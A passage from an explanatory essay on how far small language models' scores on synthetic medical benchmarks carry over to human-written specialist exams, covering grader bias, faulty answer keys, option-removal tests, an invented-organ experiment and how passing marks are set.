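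In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) calculated both patterns for language models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias. They excluded eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or barely distinguishable rankings, then compared the average Spearman correlation within each group with the average between groups.

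The capability benchmarks agreed with each other but did little to distinguish knowledge from reasoning. Model rankings on knowledge benchmarks agreed with rankings on reasoning benchmarks about as well as rankings within either group agreed with each other. For each pair of benchmarks, the team also tried to predict which questions a model would get right, first from a single ability score for both benchmarks and then from a separate score for each. If knowledge and reasoning were distinct abilities, separate scores should help most when a pair contains one benchmark of each kind. Separate scores improved predictions by 0.011 for these mixed pairs, compared with 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

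Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A synthetic benchmark and a licensing exam usually both use multiple-choice questions, so some of their agreement may come from the format.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, offers a possible reason so many benchmarks agree. Model size affects scores so strongly that statistical methods meant to uncover separate abilities largely measure size. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove any such general factor from their data.

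If a developer tests models ranging from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, scores on the benchmark and the exam may correlate mainly because larger models do better on both. A correlation that arises this way gives little reason to trust the benchmark when a small model outscores a large one, since that result is an exception to the pattern. A more useful check is to calculate the correlation among models of similar size, and to see whether the benchmark agrees better with a kidney exam than with an exam in an unrelated field.

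### How training weakens the link

The correlations above come from models that had not been specially trained on the question writer's output. Their scores on the benchmark and the exam rise together because general ability helps with both. Training on a million questions from the benchmark's pipeline also makes a model familiar with that pipeline, which helps it much more on the benchmark than on the exam.

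Adding one specially trained model to a group of twenty others may hardly change the correlation between benchmark and exam scores, even if the benchmark badly overstates that model's ability. Similarly, a pupil who memorises the fifty words on a spelling test will get full marks without writing any better, but the test may still be a good guide to how well the rest of the class writes.

Yuan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that models have an advantage on tests the models themselves wrote. The advantage isn't automatic, since Yuan and colleagues found that a few models did relatively badly on model-written tests in general. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias, but did not remove it, by making the source texts more varied.

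The advantage may extend to other models in the same family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that when GPT and Claude models graded other models' answers, they gave higher scores to answers from their own families, even after the study controlled for answer quality. Llama and Mistral models did not. The effects were small, but leading models' scores were so close that a small bias could change their order. A multiple-choice exam doesn't need a model to grade it, but developers often use one to filter synthetic questions. A grader from the teacher's family might let through questions that favor the family, or miss errors it would make itself.

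A developer can measure part of the advantage a model gets from familiarity with its own pipeline's benchmark by having another company's model write a second synthetic benchmark, using documents that were not in the training data. If the trained model gains far more on the first benchmark than on the second, much of the difference is probably due to familiarity. The second benchmark can't replace the exam, because language models from different companies may still write similar questions.

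### Who checks the answer key

Models also do much of the quality control for synthetic tests. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 2,703 doctoral-level questions about microscope images, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote from recent scientific papers. The team asked four models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Max, to rate 200 of the questions from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity and other qualities. The average ratings ranged from 3.86 to 4.71, and the team concluded that the questions were of "near-expert quality".

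No human microscopist took part in the audit, and all four auditors were models from families that were also tested, so their ratings don't settle whether the answer key is right. GPT-5.5 gave the lowest ratings and also had the lowest published score, 0.594, compared with 0.814 for the older GPT-5.2. Xiao and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 may have become more cautious, but it may also have been right on some questions where the key was wrong. Another model's rating would add little, but a specialist could check by reading the questions GPT-5.5 was marked wrong on.

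Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the test, scored 0.710, well behind several Claude and Qwen models, so the test did not obviously favour its author. The author's advantage found in other experiments is a reason to check a benchmark, but it cannot be assumed to explain every result.

Human readers find a fair number of faults in synthetic questions. For *YourBench*, twenty trained annotators checked about 2,000 questions, three per question, and judged about 85% valid, even though the questions had already passed automatic filters. Majurski and Matuszek read 120 of their textbook questions and found 111 completely correct. One faulty question asked what "the text" said about stainless steel, which the examinee would never see. Its answer key named chromium oxide, but the textbook mentioned only an oxide layer.

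Such faults can produce a large lead. Suppose 7.5% of the questions in a kidney benchmark have the wrong answer in the key, the same share as the faulty questions in that sample. If the small model has learned all of the teacher's errors and the large model shares none, these questions alone give the small model a 7.5-point lead. This is an extreme case, but it would account for more than half of the 12-point benchmark lead in the running example.

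The annotators for *YourBench* checked whether the source text supported the answers. A kidney specialist can also catch an answer that is supported only by an outdated textbook. The best procedure is for the specialist to answer a random sample of questions without seeing the key, then review each answer that differs from it. This takes a few hours for a hundred questions, much less work than generating millions.

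### QwQ-Med-3: a large synthetic gain that mostly stayed behind

Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, started from a medical knowledge graph, a database that records facts as links between concepts. One chain of links runs from diabetes to kidney disease to anaemia. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn chains of one to three links into 24,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly about imaginary patients, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write worked answers. They then trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ on these questions and answers to produce QwQ-Med-3.

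They built their test, ICD-Bench, from the same graph with the same method. It has 3,675 questions in 15 categories of disease, each based on a chain of two to five links. To keep the test separate from the training data, they removed training questions that used exactly the same chain as a test question or had very similar wording. They deliberately allowed partial overlap between chains. For example, the model could learn from one training question that diabetes leads to kidney disease and from another that kidney disease causes anaemia. A test question could then require it to combine the two facts.

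This is a sensible way to test whether a model can combine facts it has learned, but it is much less suitable for comparing that model with one that never trained on the graph. On ICD-Bench, QwQ-Med-3 beat its base model and another open model by 10–20%. It also outscored two much larger commercial models, OpenAI's o3 (released in April 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (first released in March 2025).

On established medical question sets, which the team had not generated from the graph, the gains nearly disappeared:

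| Question set | Base model | QwQ-Med-3 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing) | 85.6% | 82.7% | −2.9 |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 69.3% | 71.0% | +1.8 |
| Medical subjects from MMLU | 90.5% | 90.6% | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA (questions about research papers) | 71.0% | 76.0% | +5.0 |

The average change was a gain of 1 point. The largest gain was on PubMedQA, which isn't an exam for people. That gain shrank to 0.2 points when both models answered each question several times and took a majority vote. The loss on MedQA shrank too, but only to 1.7 points.

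Dedhia and colleagues argue that these sets mainly test the recall of facts, while their training teaches a model to connect facts. But the score fell on MedQA, which consists largely of vignette questions. The base model's high starting scores left little room for improvement on some sets, but this can't explain a loss. It seems more likely that much of the gain on ICD-Bench came from facts and question patterns in this particular graph, and that the exams required relatively few of them.

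### EntiGraph: synthetic text that raised a human-written exam score

Gains from synthetic training can carry over, however. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes EntiGraph, a method for teaching a model the contents of a small collection of documents. A language model lists the important people, things and ideas in a document, then writes passages explaining how pairs and groups of three relate to each other. The small model trains on these passages without practising exam questions, so any gain is much less likely to come from familiarity with the question writer's style.

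In one experiment, the documents were 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses on the teaching platform Coursera. Training on the synthetic passages raised the score of Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 48.3% to 53.9% on the courses' exam questions, which no language model wrote. Training on simple rewordings of the transcripts helped less.

Some models trained on very small amounts of synthetic text could not follow the answer format reliably, so Yang began the comparison at the point where fewer than 5% of answers were unreadable. That was reasonable, but following the format better could still account for part of a gain of this size.

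The main experiment gives stronger evidence. Yang took 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading test with human-written questions, and turned their 1.3 million tokens (words or parts of words) into 455 million tokens of synthetic text. After training on this text, the small model's score without access to the originals rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the originals alone slightly lowered its score.

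The version of GPT-4 Turbo available in August 2024 wrote the synthetic passages. Without access to the texts, it scored 51.3% on the same questions, lower than the much smaller model trained on its passages. When given the relevant text, it scored 86.1%. The small model's lead over GPT-4 Turbo without the texts came from training on the material, so it doesn't show which model is better at reading comprehension.

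Yang also checked whether the small model had simply picked up GPT-4 Turbo's abilities. When Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as strong as the small model, wrote the passages instead, the small model's scores were lower but rose at the same rate with more text. With enough text, the small model still outscored GPT-4 Turbo. So most of the improvement probably came from learning the documents.

A course exam is a favourable case, because its questions cover the same lectures that the model studied. A medical board doesn't write its kidney exam from the developer's documents, so less of the training will be relevant. Llama 3 8B also had more room to improve, because it had missed about half of the course questions, while QwQ had missed only about one in seven on MedQA. The contrast between the two projects shows that a developer can't predict carry-over from the amount of synthetic data alone, but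 it doesn't prove that passages teach better than questions.

### The carry-over calculation

In the running example, the developer can make a first estimate of how much of the benchmark gain carries over to the exam, because the base model took both tests. Without the base model's exam score, the developer couldn't tell how much of the trained model's 78% came from the new training.

| | Synthetic benchmark | Specialist exam |
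|---|---|---|
| Base model's score | 55% | 62% |
| Trained model's score | 82% | 78% |
| Gain | 27 points | 16 points |
| Room left above the base model | 45 points | 38 points |
| Gain as a share of that room | 60% | 42% |
| Lead over the large model | 12 points | 5 points |

The simplest measure is the exam gain divided by the benchmark gain, 16/27, which suggests that 59% of the gain carried over. This slightly understates the carryover because the base model already got more questions right on the exam than on the benchmark, so it had less room to improve. As a share of the room left, the gain was 27/45, or 60%, on the benchmark and 16/38, or 42%, on the exam. By this measure, the exam gain was 70% as large as the benchmark gain.

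Dividing by the room left for improvement assumes that a perfect kidney specialist would score 100% on both tests. If some of the benchmark's answer keys are wrong, the specialist would score lower, a model trained by the same teacher could outscore the specialist, and the 60% would be hard to interpret. The exam figure is more dependable because the board removes questions with faulty keys.

A third method uses models that did not train on the synthetic questions. The base model and the large model differ by 15 points on the benchmark and 11 on the exam, so each benchmark point corresponds to about 0.73 exam points. At that rate, a 27-point gain on the benchmark should bring about 20 points on the exam. The trained model gained 16, or about 80% of that. Two models are too few for a reliable estimate, and a developer should use at least ten, preferably of similar size. Still, the calculation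 shows why a smaller gain on the exam doesn't prove that the model was tuned to the benchmark, since models' scores may simply be closer together on the exam.

Roughly 60% to 80% of the gain carried over, depending on the method. That is far better than for QwQ-Med-3, and a developer could fairly say that the training improved the model's performance on kidney exams. Less of the lead over the large model carried over. At 0.73 exam points per benchmark point, a 12-point lead on the benchmark should have become a lead of almost 9 points on the exam, but it was only 5.

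These figures don't show how much of the 16-point gain comes from knowledge of kidney medicine. The developer can get some idea by giving the base model and the trained model an exam in another specialty, written by the same board in the same format. Suppose the trained model scores 7 points higher than the base model on a heart exam, although its training questions were all about kidneys. About 7 of the 16 points might then reflect general skill at medical exams, and the other 9 knowledge of kidney medicine. The share from kidney medicine could be higher, because the specialties overlap, and a model that has learned about blood pressure and fluid retention from kidney questions should do better on a heart exam too.

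## How question style changes the scores of small and large models

Comparing a kidney exam with a heart exam helps separate kidney knowledge from exam skill, but only for exams in one board's style. A different question style can change both models' scores, sometimes by different amounts. This matters when a specialist model has been trained on machine-written questions and is then tested on an exam written by people.

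### How machine-written questions differ from specialists' questions

Experts often can't tell AI-written exam questions from human-written ones. Bedi, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *QUEST-AI*, gave GPT-4 sample questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination and had it write new ones in the same format. They mixed 50 of these with 50 human-written sample questions. Three physicians and two medical students answered all 100 and guessed whether GPT-4 or a human had written each one. Their guesses were right 51.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

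The physicians found more problems with the machine-written questions when they checked them against reference works. Of the 50 questions, 18 were rejected by at least one of the three physicians. Nine of these had more than one correct option, six had the wrong option marked correct in the answer key, and three had no correct option.

These faults barely affected models' scores. Five openly available models each scored within 4 points of their human-written score when they took the machine-written questions. Qwen2 72B, one of the five, agreed with GPT-4's key on 41 of the 50 machine-written questions, but all three physicians had approved only 32, so at least nine of its marks came from questions that a physician had rejected. Some of those marks may be fair, since a question with two correct options can still have one of them in the key. Even so, normal-looking scores are not evidence that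 the questions are sound.

Damor, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave 100 dental interns 60 questions on root canal treatment and related topics. Faculty wrote half, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the other half, which nobody edited. Ten reviewers tried to identify the source of each question and were right 29% of the time on average. That is much worse than guessing, so the two kinds probably did look different, but the reviewers mixed up which was which.

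The interns found Claude's questions easier, with 84% answering the median one correctly, compared with 71.5% for the median faculty question. Weak wrong options are a likely reason. Test writers call wrong options distractors and consider one useless if fewer than 5% of examinees choose it. All three distractors were useless in five of Claude's 30 questions and in none of the faculty's. *From Model to Classroom* (2025), a study of questions in Portuguese, also found that students chose human-written distractors more often than machine-written ones.

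Other studies disagree about whether machine-written questions are easier than human-written ones. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, 24 interns and residents got 78% of the machine-written questions right and 69% of the human-written ones. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* also found machine-written questions easier. In *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, the scores were 70% and 64%, a difference that could be chance. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* found almost no gap across 24 matched pairs. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* also found almost none.

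Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, found the opposite. They tested 73 doctors preparing for a national exam in Singapore. The doctors averaged 19.1 out of 30 on questions that ChatGPT-5.1 had drafted and educators had edited, and 21.1 on questions that educators had written. Editing may partly explain these mixed results. People had edited or selected the questions in the Singapore study and the study of matched pairs, but not in the dental study.

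Even after editing, the machine-drafted Singapore questions were worse than the educators' own at separating strong doctors from weak ones. Testers measure this with a discrimination index, which is 0 when success on a question is unrelated to success on the rest of the test. It averaged 0.09 for the machine-drafted questions and 0.18 for the educators', although the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* reported averages of 0.19 and 0.29 among 159 medical students. Several of the other studies found no clear difference.

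Weak discrimination makes a test noisy. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.38 for the machine-drafted half of the Singapore test and 0.60 for the other half. Sze and colleagues estimated that a test would need 116 machine-drafted questions to reach a reliability of 0.70, but only 48 written by educators. The doctors' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.49, which is about the most their reliabilities allow. Two tests can't normally correlate at more than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here is 0.48. So the machine-drafted questions seem to have measured the same ability as the educators' questions, but less precisely.

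Earlier evidence adds little. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies published up to November 2024. Experts rated GPT-4's questions about as highly as human-written ones, but the reviewers had very low certainty in this result, and only five of the studies included human-written questions for comparison.

### Cues, length, options and images

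A question can also contain cues that point to its answer. *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education* notes that guides for question writers warn against making the correct option conspicuously long. In that study's question bank, option length was only weakly related to discrimination, but the researchers did not test other cues, such as grammar.

Automatic checks may miss cues that an examinee would notice. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* compared models' reviews of questions with those of an expert panel. Claude and Gemini agreed almost perfectly with the experts about which questions had negative wording, but not about which had a correct option that stood out. If one model writes the questions and another checks them, questions with a conspicuous correct option can end up in both the training data and the synthetic benchmark.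 The small model then learns to look for this cue, which a careful exam board would remove.

Even human-written questions vary greatly in length. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average question in MedQA, the US licensing set, is four times as long as the average in MedMCQA, the Indian entrance-exam set. Most MedQA questions are vignettes, while most MedMCQA questions ask for a single fact. Machine-written questions can also require more than recalling a single fact. In the dental study, Claude was free to choose the format, and 23 of its 30 questions required the examinee to apply or analyse knowledge, mostly in clinical vignettes.

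The contrast is clearer for questions about medical images. The older sets that Zuo and colleagues examined contain short questions generated automatically from image captions. The image questions in MedXpertQA come from exams and similar sources for physicians. They are more than twice as long as those in the automatic set with the longest questions, and they often include a patient's history and test results. A small model that reads only text can't answer them. If the developer drops the image questions from an exam, they must score both models on the remaining questions, and the claim covers only those.

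The number of options in a multiple-choice question affects the size of one model's lead over another. Suppose a model knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses evenly among *k* options on the rest. Its expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. With four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers scores 70% on average, and one that knows 50% scores 62.5%. With ten options, they score 64% and 55%. The lead grows from 7.5 points to 9 even though the models know the same share of the answers as before.

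Real models do better than this because they can rule some options out, so the quality of the distractors matters too. Zuo and colleagues removed distractors that few people had chosen, then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new ones until each text question had ten options. Licensed physicians reviewed the results. These changes made the questions harder, but they also made the exam partly machine-written.

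### An exam about an organ that doesn't exist

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tried to measure how well models answer medical questions on a subject they cannot know. A physician invented an organ, the Glianorex, and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words. Each model then wrote four-option questions from its own textbook, 264 by GPT-4 Turbo and 224 by Claude. The two models also translated their questions into French, for a total of 488 in each language.

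Fourteen models answered the questions without seeing either textbook. They averaged 64% overall, with 65.7% in English and 61.8% in French. Two physicians each answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27%, about what guessing would give. The physicians reported that many questions required recalling invented facts, so they had guessed.

One sample question shows how a model could score better. It describes a man with mood swings and tremors who works night shifts, takes little exercise, eats badly and drinks. The correct option combines a laboratory test with a supplement, exercise, no alcohol, a better sleep schedule and stress management. Two of the other options propose surgery and a transplant. An examinee can match the correct option to the man's habits without knowing what a Glianorex is.

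Griot and colleagues then removed the text of the questions and showed another model, DeepSeek-V3, only the options. Its average score fell from 70.1% to 46.5%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference, with or without the question text. The team found invented facts about the organ, assumptions carried over from real diseases, and exam tactics such as choosing the most specific option in its written reasoning. The options it chose were not significantly longer than the rest, so it was not simply picking the longest one.

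The experiment also included two small medical models, Meerkat and InternistAI, both based on Mistral 7B. Meerkat is especially relevant because its developers trained it only on multiple-choice questions, some of which a model had generated from textbooks. Averaged over both sets of questions, the scores were:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base model) | 57% | 53% |
| Meerkat | 62% | 49% |
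| InternistAI | 63% | 60% |

Both medical models beat their base models in English on questions about an organ that their training could not have covered. In French, Meerkat lost this advantage, but InternistAI still scored about 7 points above its base. Griot and colleagues include this InternistAI score in their detailed results, although they state that the improvement did not carry over to French. InternistAI was trained on general text and medical textbooks as well as questions. The contrast suggests that what Meerkat learned was more closely tied to questions in English, though comparing two models can't establish the cause.

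Meerkat's gain of about 5 points in English roughly indicates how much question practice alone can add. Griot and colleagues report that Meerkat beat its base model by 18.6% on ordinary medical benchmarks. If these figures are comparable, most of its improvement on those benchmarks came from something other than exam technique.

The main objection to the experiment is that language models wrote all the questions. The correct options may share patterns of phrasing that other language models can detect and that a human writer would avoid. If so, the 64% is stronger evidence about machine-written questions than about medical exams.

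Griot and colleagues took several precautions against this. The physician's account was the single source for both textbooks, and a physician checked the tables of contents and a sample of the text. Two models from different companies wrote the questions. The team varied the patients' age and sex, shuffled the options so that the correct one appeared equally often in each position, and had people audit samples. Two physicians rated 100 of the questions at 6.9 out of 7 for quality.

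These steps deal with errors, repetition and the position of the answer, but they would not remove questions whose correct option sounds more complete than the others. Physicians scored only 27%, so people did not find the cues obvious, but a language model may detect patterns that people overlook. GPT-4 Turbo showed no sign of an advantage on questions it had written, scoring 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's. Specialists would have to write a Glianorex exam by hand to settle whether models benefit from such cues.

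Some of the 64% also reflects reasonable inference. For example, advising a heavy drinker to stop drinking is sound medicine whatever organ is involved. The experiment shows that a model can score well above chance without the specific knowledge a question is supposed to test, but it doesn't show that tricks account for all of the score above chance.

### The same human-written questions without their options

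Nananukul and Kejriwal avoided the problem of machine-written questions by changing the format of existing ones. Of their 3,076 questions, 1,273 came from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from MedBullets, a set of vignettes for licensing exam preparation. Their twelve main models were a smaller and a larger one from each provider, and they tested two extra open models to check the effect of size.

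In the first of three settings, the models answered ordinary multiple-choice questions. In the second, they saw the question without its options and wrote their own answer, which Claude Sonnet 5 compared with the answer key. In the third, they saw only the options and tried to reconstruct the question. The second and third settings left out PubMedQA, where the options are always yes, no or maybe.

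Without answer options, the average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The drop ranged from 24 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 40 for MedGemma 4B, and MedGemma 27B, the other medical model, lost 37.6. The larger model's average lead over the smaller one from the same family grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and it grew in all six pairs.

The grading seems sound. A veterinarian with clinical training reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and agreed with 49, calling the other borderline. But missing knowledge doesn't explain all of the drop in scores. One MedMCQA question, for example, asks for "the true statement" about a tooth, which nobody can answer reliably without seeing the statements. The larger average drop on MedMCQA (about 36 points, compared with 29 on MedQA) fits this explanation, although MedMCQA differs in other ways too.

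The models also used fewer tokens when they had no answer options. Counting both the prompt and the answer, MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and 180 without, while Llama 4 Maverick used about 1,800 and 570. Part of the difference comes from the long PubMedQA questions in the setting with options, but the models evidently also wrote much shorter answers without them. A model that reasons less may make more mistakes, and MedGemma 27B's token use fell more than that of its larger rivals. The experiment therefore changed both the options and the amount of reasoning.

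Nananukul and Kejriwal note that the gap between small and large models grew in percentage points but not in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Scores of 90% and 80% are 10 points apart, and scores of 60% and 40% are 20 points apart, but in both cases the stronger model's odds are 2.25 times the weaker model's. A harder test can therefore widen the gap in points without being especially hard for small models.

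The guessing formula leads to the same conclusion. If models guessed among four options whenever they had no answer, a 13.4-point gap without options would shrink to 10.1 points with them, which matches the observed gap. The models didn't actually behave this way, since pure guessing would have raised the average only to about 63%, not 82.3%. Still, the wider gap alone doesn't prove that small models depend more on the options, and a change in the order of the models is better evidence.

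Removing the answer options changed the models' ranking on the three sets used in both settings. With options, MedGemma 27B scored 86.1%, ahead of Mistral Large 3 (84.9%) and Llama 4 Maverick (84.5%). Without options, it scored 48.5%, behind Mistral Large 3 (57.1%) and Llama 4 Maverick (53.4%). Neither a ceiling on scores nor ordinary guessing can produce a reversal like this, though the shorter answers might have contributed to it.

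Other studies also found that removing the answer options can lower scores substantially, and that the drop varies by exam. In *ROUNDS* (2026), average accuracy on medical questions was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. The small model Qwen3-4B lost 16.6 points on MedQA but 54 points on a set of dermatology questions, falling from 79% to 25%. Model size doesn't fully explain these drops, because the medical models Med42-70B and Med42-8B lost similar amounts on the dermatology set, 40 and 42 points.

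*AnesSuite* (2025) found more support for multiple choice. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to convert a selection of anaesthesiology questions to an open-ended format, and models' scores on these correlated strongly with their multiple-choice accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because multiple choice can rank models well in general and still overrate one that has had special training. Across Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve main models, scores with and without options correlate at about 0.90, yet MedGemma 27B lost its lead when the options were removed.

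### What reconstructing a question reveals

Nananukul and Kejriwal designed the third setting to test memory. If a model can write the question after seeing only its four options, that question may have been in its training data. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructed 9.3%. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. The difference was 14.5 points when models answered without options.

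A model can work out a question from its options, so this may not be evidence of contamination. If the options are four drugs for high blood pressure, for example, the question is probably about treating high blood pressure. Nananukul and Kejriwal's own checks favour inference over contamination. They had Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 reconstructions that the grader had accepted, in two independent passes. In both passes, Claude judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

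Another check gave models the first half of a question to complete. Naming the dataset it came from did not help. Only 10 of 2,160 completions matched the original nearly word for word when the dataset was named, and 4 when it was not. The link between reconstructing a question and answering it correctly also disappeared once the analysis compared models on the same question. Some questions are apparently easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

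The probe can't rule out contamination, because a model may have learned from a question without being able to reproduce it. It is better evidence of how much the options reveal. If a model can often infer what a question is about from the options alone, they supply information that a doctor with a real patient would not have.

### A lead that depends on the exam

A small model can lead on one exam and trail on another in the same field. Nananukul and Kejriwal's results for Qwen 3.5 9B, released in March 2026, and the much larger but older Llama 4 Maverick show this clearly:

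| Question set | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen's lead | Qwen's lead without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 91.9% | 89.9% | +2.0 | −5.6 |
| MedMCQA | 74.1% | 79.4% | −5.3 | −7.9 |
| MedBullets | 77.2% | 79.2% | −2.0 | −9.3 |
| PubMedQA | 80.8% | 80.8% | 0.0 | not tested |

A developer who reported only MedQA could say that a 9-billion-parameter model beats a 400-billion-parameter one on medical licensing questions, but the other three sets would not support a broader claim.

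The difference between MedQA and MedMCQA makes sense if a small model can reason through a vignette but has less room to store isolated facts. This can't be the full explanation, because MedBullets also consists of vignettes, and Qwen trailed there. MedBullets is newer and harder than MedQA, so Qwen may have had less exposure to its questions or more trouble answering them. The gap could also easily be chance, since 2 points on 303 questions is only six questions.

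Qwen's deficit without options is partly due to its settings. It used a reasoning mode on the multiple-choice test, with about 5,700 tokens per question, but answered without that mode when it had no options, with only about 530. Turning the reasoning mode off lowered its multiple-choice score by about 3 points. The drop may have been larger on open-ended questions, which Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test with the mode on.

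A comparison also depends on how many questions can separate the models. All twelve main models correctly answered the same 1,448 of the 3,076 questions (47%) and missed the same 107. These questions add the same number of marks to every model's score, so the ranking depends on the remaining 1,521, about half the total. A modest change in the mix of questions can therefore reverse a small lead.

Some of the 107 questions that every model missed may be faulty. On 94 of them, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the keys of these questions and of 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. It flagged 125 in total as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or open to another answer. Removing them hardly changed the models' rankings, so faulty keys do not explain the rankings.

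### Three ways to change the format

A developer can check whether a lead depends on the format by running both models again on three altered versions of the exam: one without the answer options, one with the options but no questions, and one with different options.

For the version without answer options, a specialist should first remove questions that make no sense on their own, such as "Which of these statements is true?" *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), which uses a collection of over 38,000 exam questions, makes a question open-ended only if its text alone is enough to answer it. For some of the others, the model must list every correct statement instead of choosing a combination such as "C and D". These and similar changes were possible for 68% of the original questions.

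The developer should then rescore the multiple-choice version on the same reduced set. Both models need the same opportunity to reason in each format. A specialist who doesn't know which model wrote each answer should grade at least a sample, because several wordings may be correct.

In the running example, suppose that all 200 kidney questions make sense without their options. The results are:

| | With options | Without options |
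|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 78% (156 correct) | 47% (94 correct) |
| Large model | 73% (146 correct) | 54% (108 correct) |
| Trained model's lead | +5 points | −7 points |

Without answer options, the trained model loses 31 points and the large model loses 19. The small model is better at choosing the answer from a list, while the large model is better at producing it. The training may still have taught the small model something about kidneys, which the developer can check by running the base model without options as well. If the base model scored 36%, training would have added 11 points on questions without options. It would then have improved the small model's knowledge, or its ability to use that knowledge, without bringing it level with the large model.

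The second version shows only the options and asks the model to choose one. With four options, guessing gives 25%. The kidney exam is new, so neither model can remember its questions. A score well above 25% must therefore come from cues in the options or from general medical knowledge about which option is plausible. If the trained model scored 45% and the large model 33%, the trained model would be getting more help from the options. But the developer can't subtract these scores from the exam results, because a model may know the answer to a question that it could also have guessed. The developer would learn more by dropping the questions that either model answers correctly from the options alone and checking whether the lead remains on the rest.

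For the third version, the developer keeps the question and changes the options. Changing their order is the easiest test, but it may reveal little. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling the options changed average accuracy by less than 1 point for the two models tested. Replacing the original distractors with ones written by a language model lowered average accuracy from 66.7% to 59.2%.

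Specialists should write the new distractors for the kidney exam, preferably from mistakes trainees make. If the teacher model wrote them, the small model might recognise their style. The developer can also replace the correct option with "none of the answers is correct" on some questions. Griot and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often failed to notice that no option was right. A model that relies on choosing the most plausible option will do badly on these questions. Working out the answer before looking for it among the options gives a model a better chance.

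Both models will probably lose marks on all three versions, so a drop in the small model's score means little unless its lead also changes. If it still leads with new distractors and with the options removed, question style is unlikely to be the reason. The kidney model loses its lead when the options are removed, so its developer can claim that it beats the larger model on multiple-choice kidney questions, but not on kidney questions in general.

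## What passing marks and percentiles mean when the examinee is a model

Developers often describe a small model's exam result as they would a person's, saying that it passed, reached the 90th percentile, or beat the experts. The kidney model's 78% could be a comfortable pass or a mediocre score, depending on how hard the exam was and who else took it. Passing marks and percentiles are also based on assumptions about people, some of which are false for a model.

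### How a panel sets a passing mark

Many licensing and certification boards set passing marks with the Angoff method. A panel of specialists agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who knows just enough to deserve to pass. Each panelist then estimates what share of borderline candidates would answer each question correctly. The board averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the passing mark.

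Here is an invented example with three judges and four kidney questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret a routine test of kidney function | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Choose a blood pressure drug | 75% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Decide when to start dialysis | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Recognise a rare inherited disease | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |

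A borderline candidate should get 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.65 + 0.50 = 2.8 of these four questions right, or 70%. If the estimates for the whole 200-question exam have the same average, the passing mark is 140. The base model fails with 124, while the trained model (156) and the large model (146) both pass. The developer can truthfully say that training turned a fail into a pass, but the passing mark doesn't help choose between the two models that passed.

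Judges' estimates are rough even when the examinees are people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which experts' ratings of difficulty agreed only moderately with examinees' results. Some boards therefore show judges real results and let them revise their estimates.

The judges gave the rare-disease question 50% because most kidney doctors seldom see a case. That question may be no harder than the one about routine tests for a model that learned from textbooks. The model can reach 140 with a mix of right and wrong answers that a borderline candidate would be unlikely to produce.

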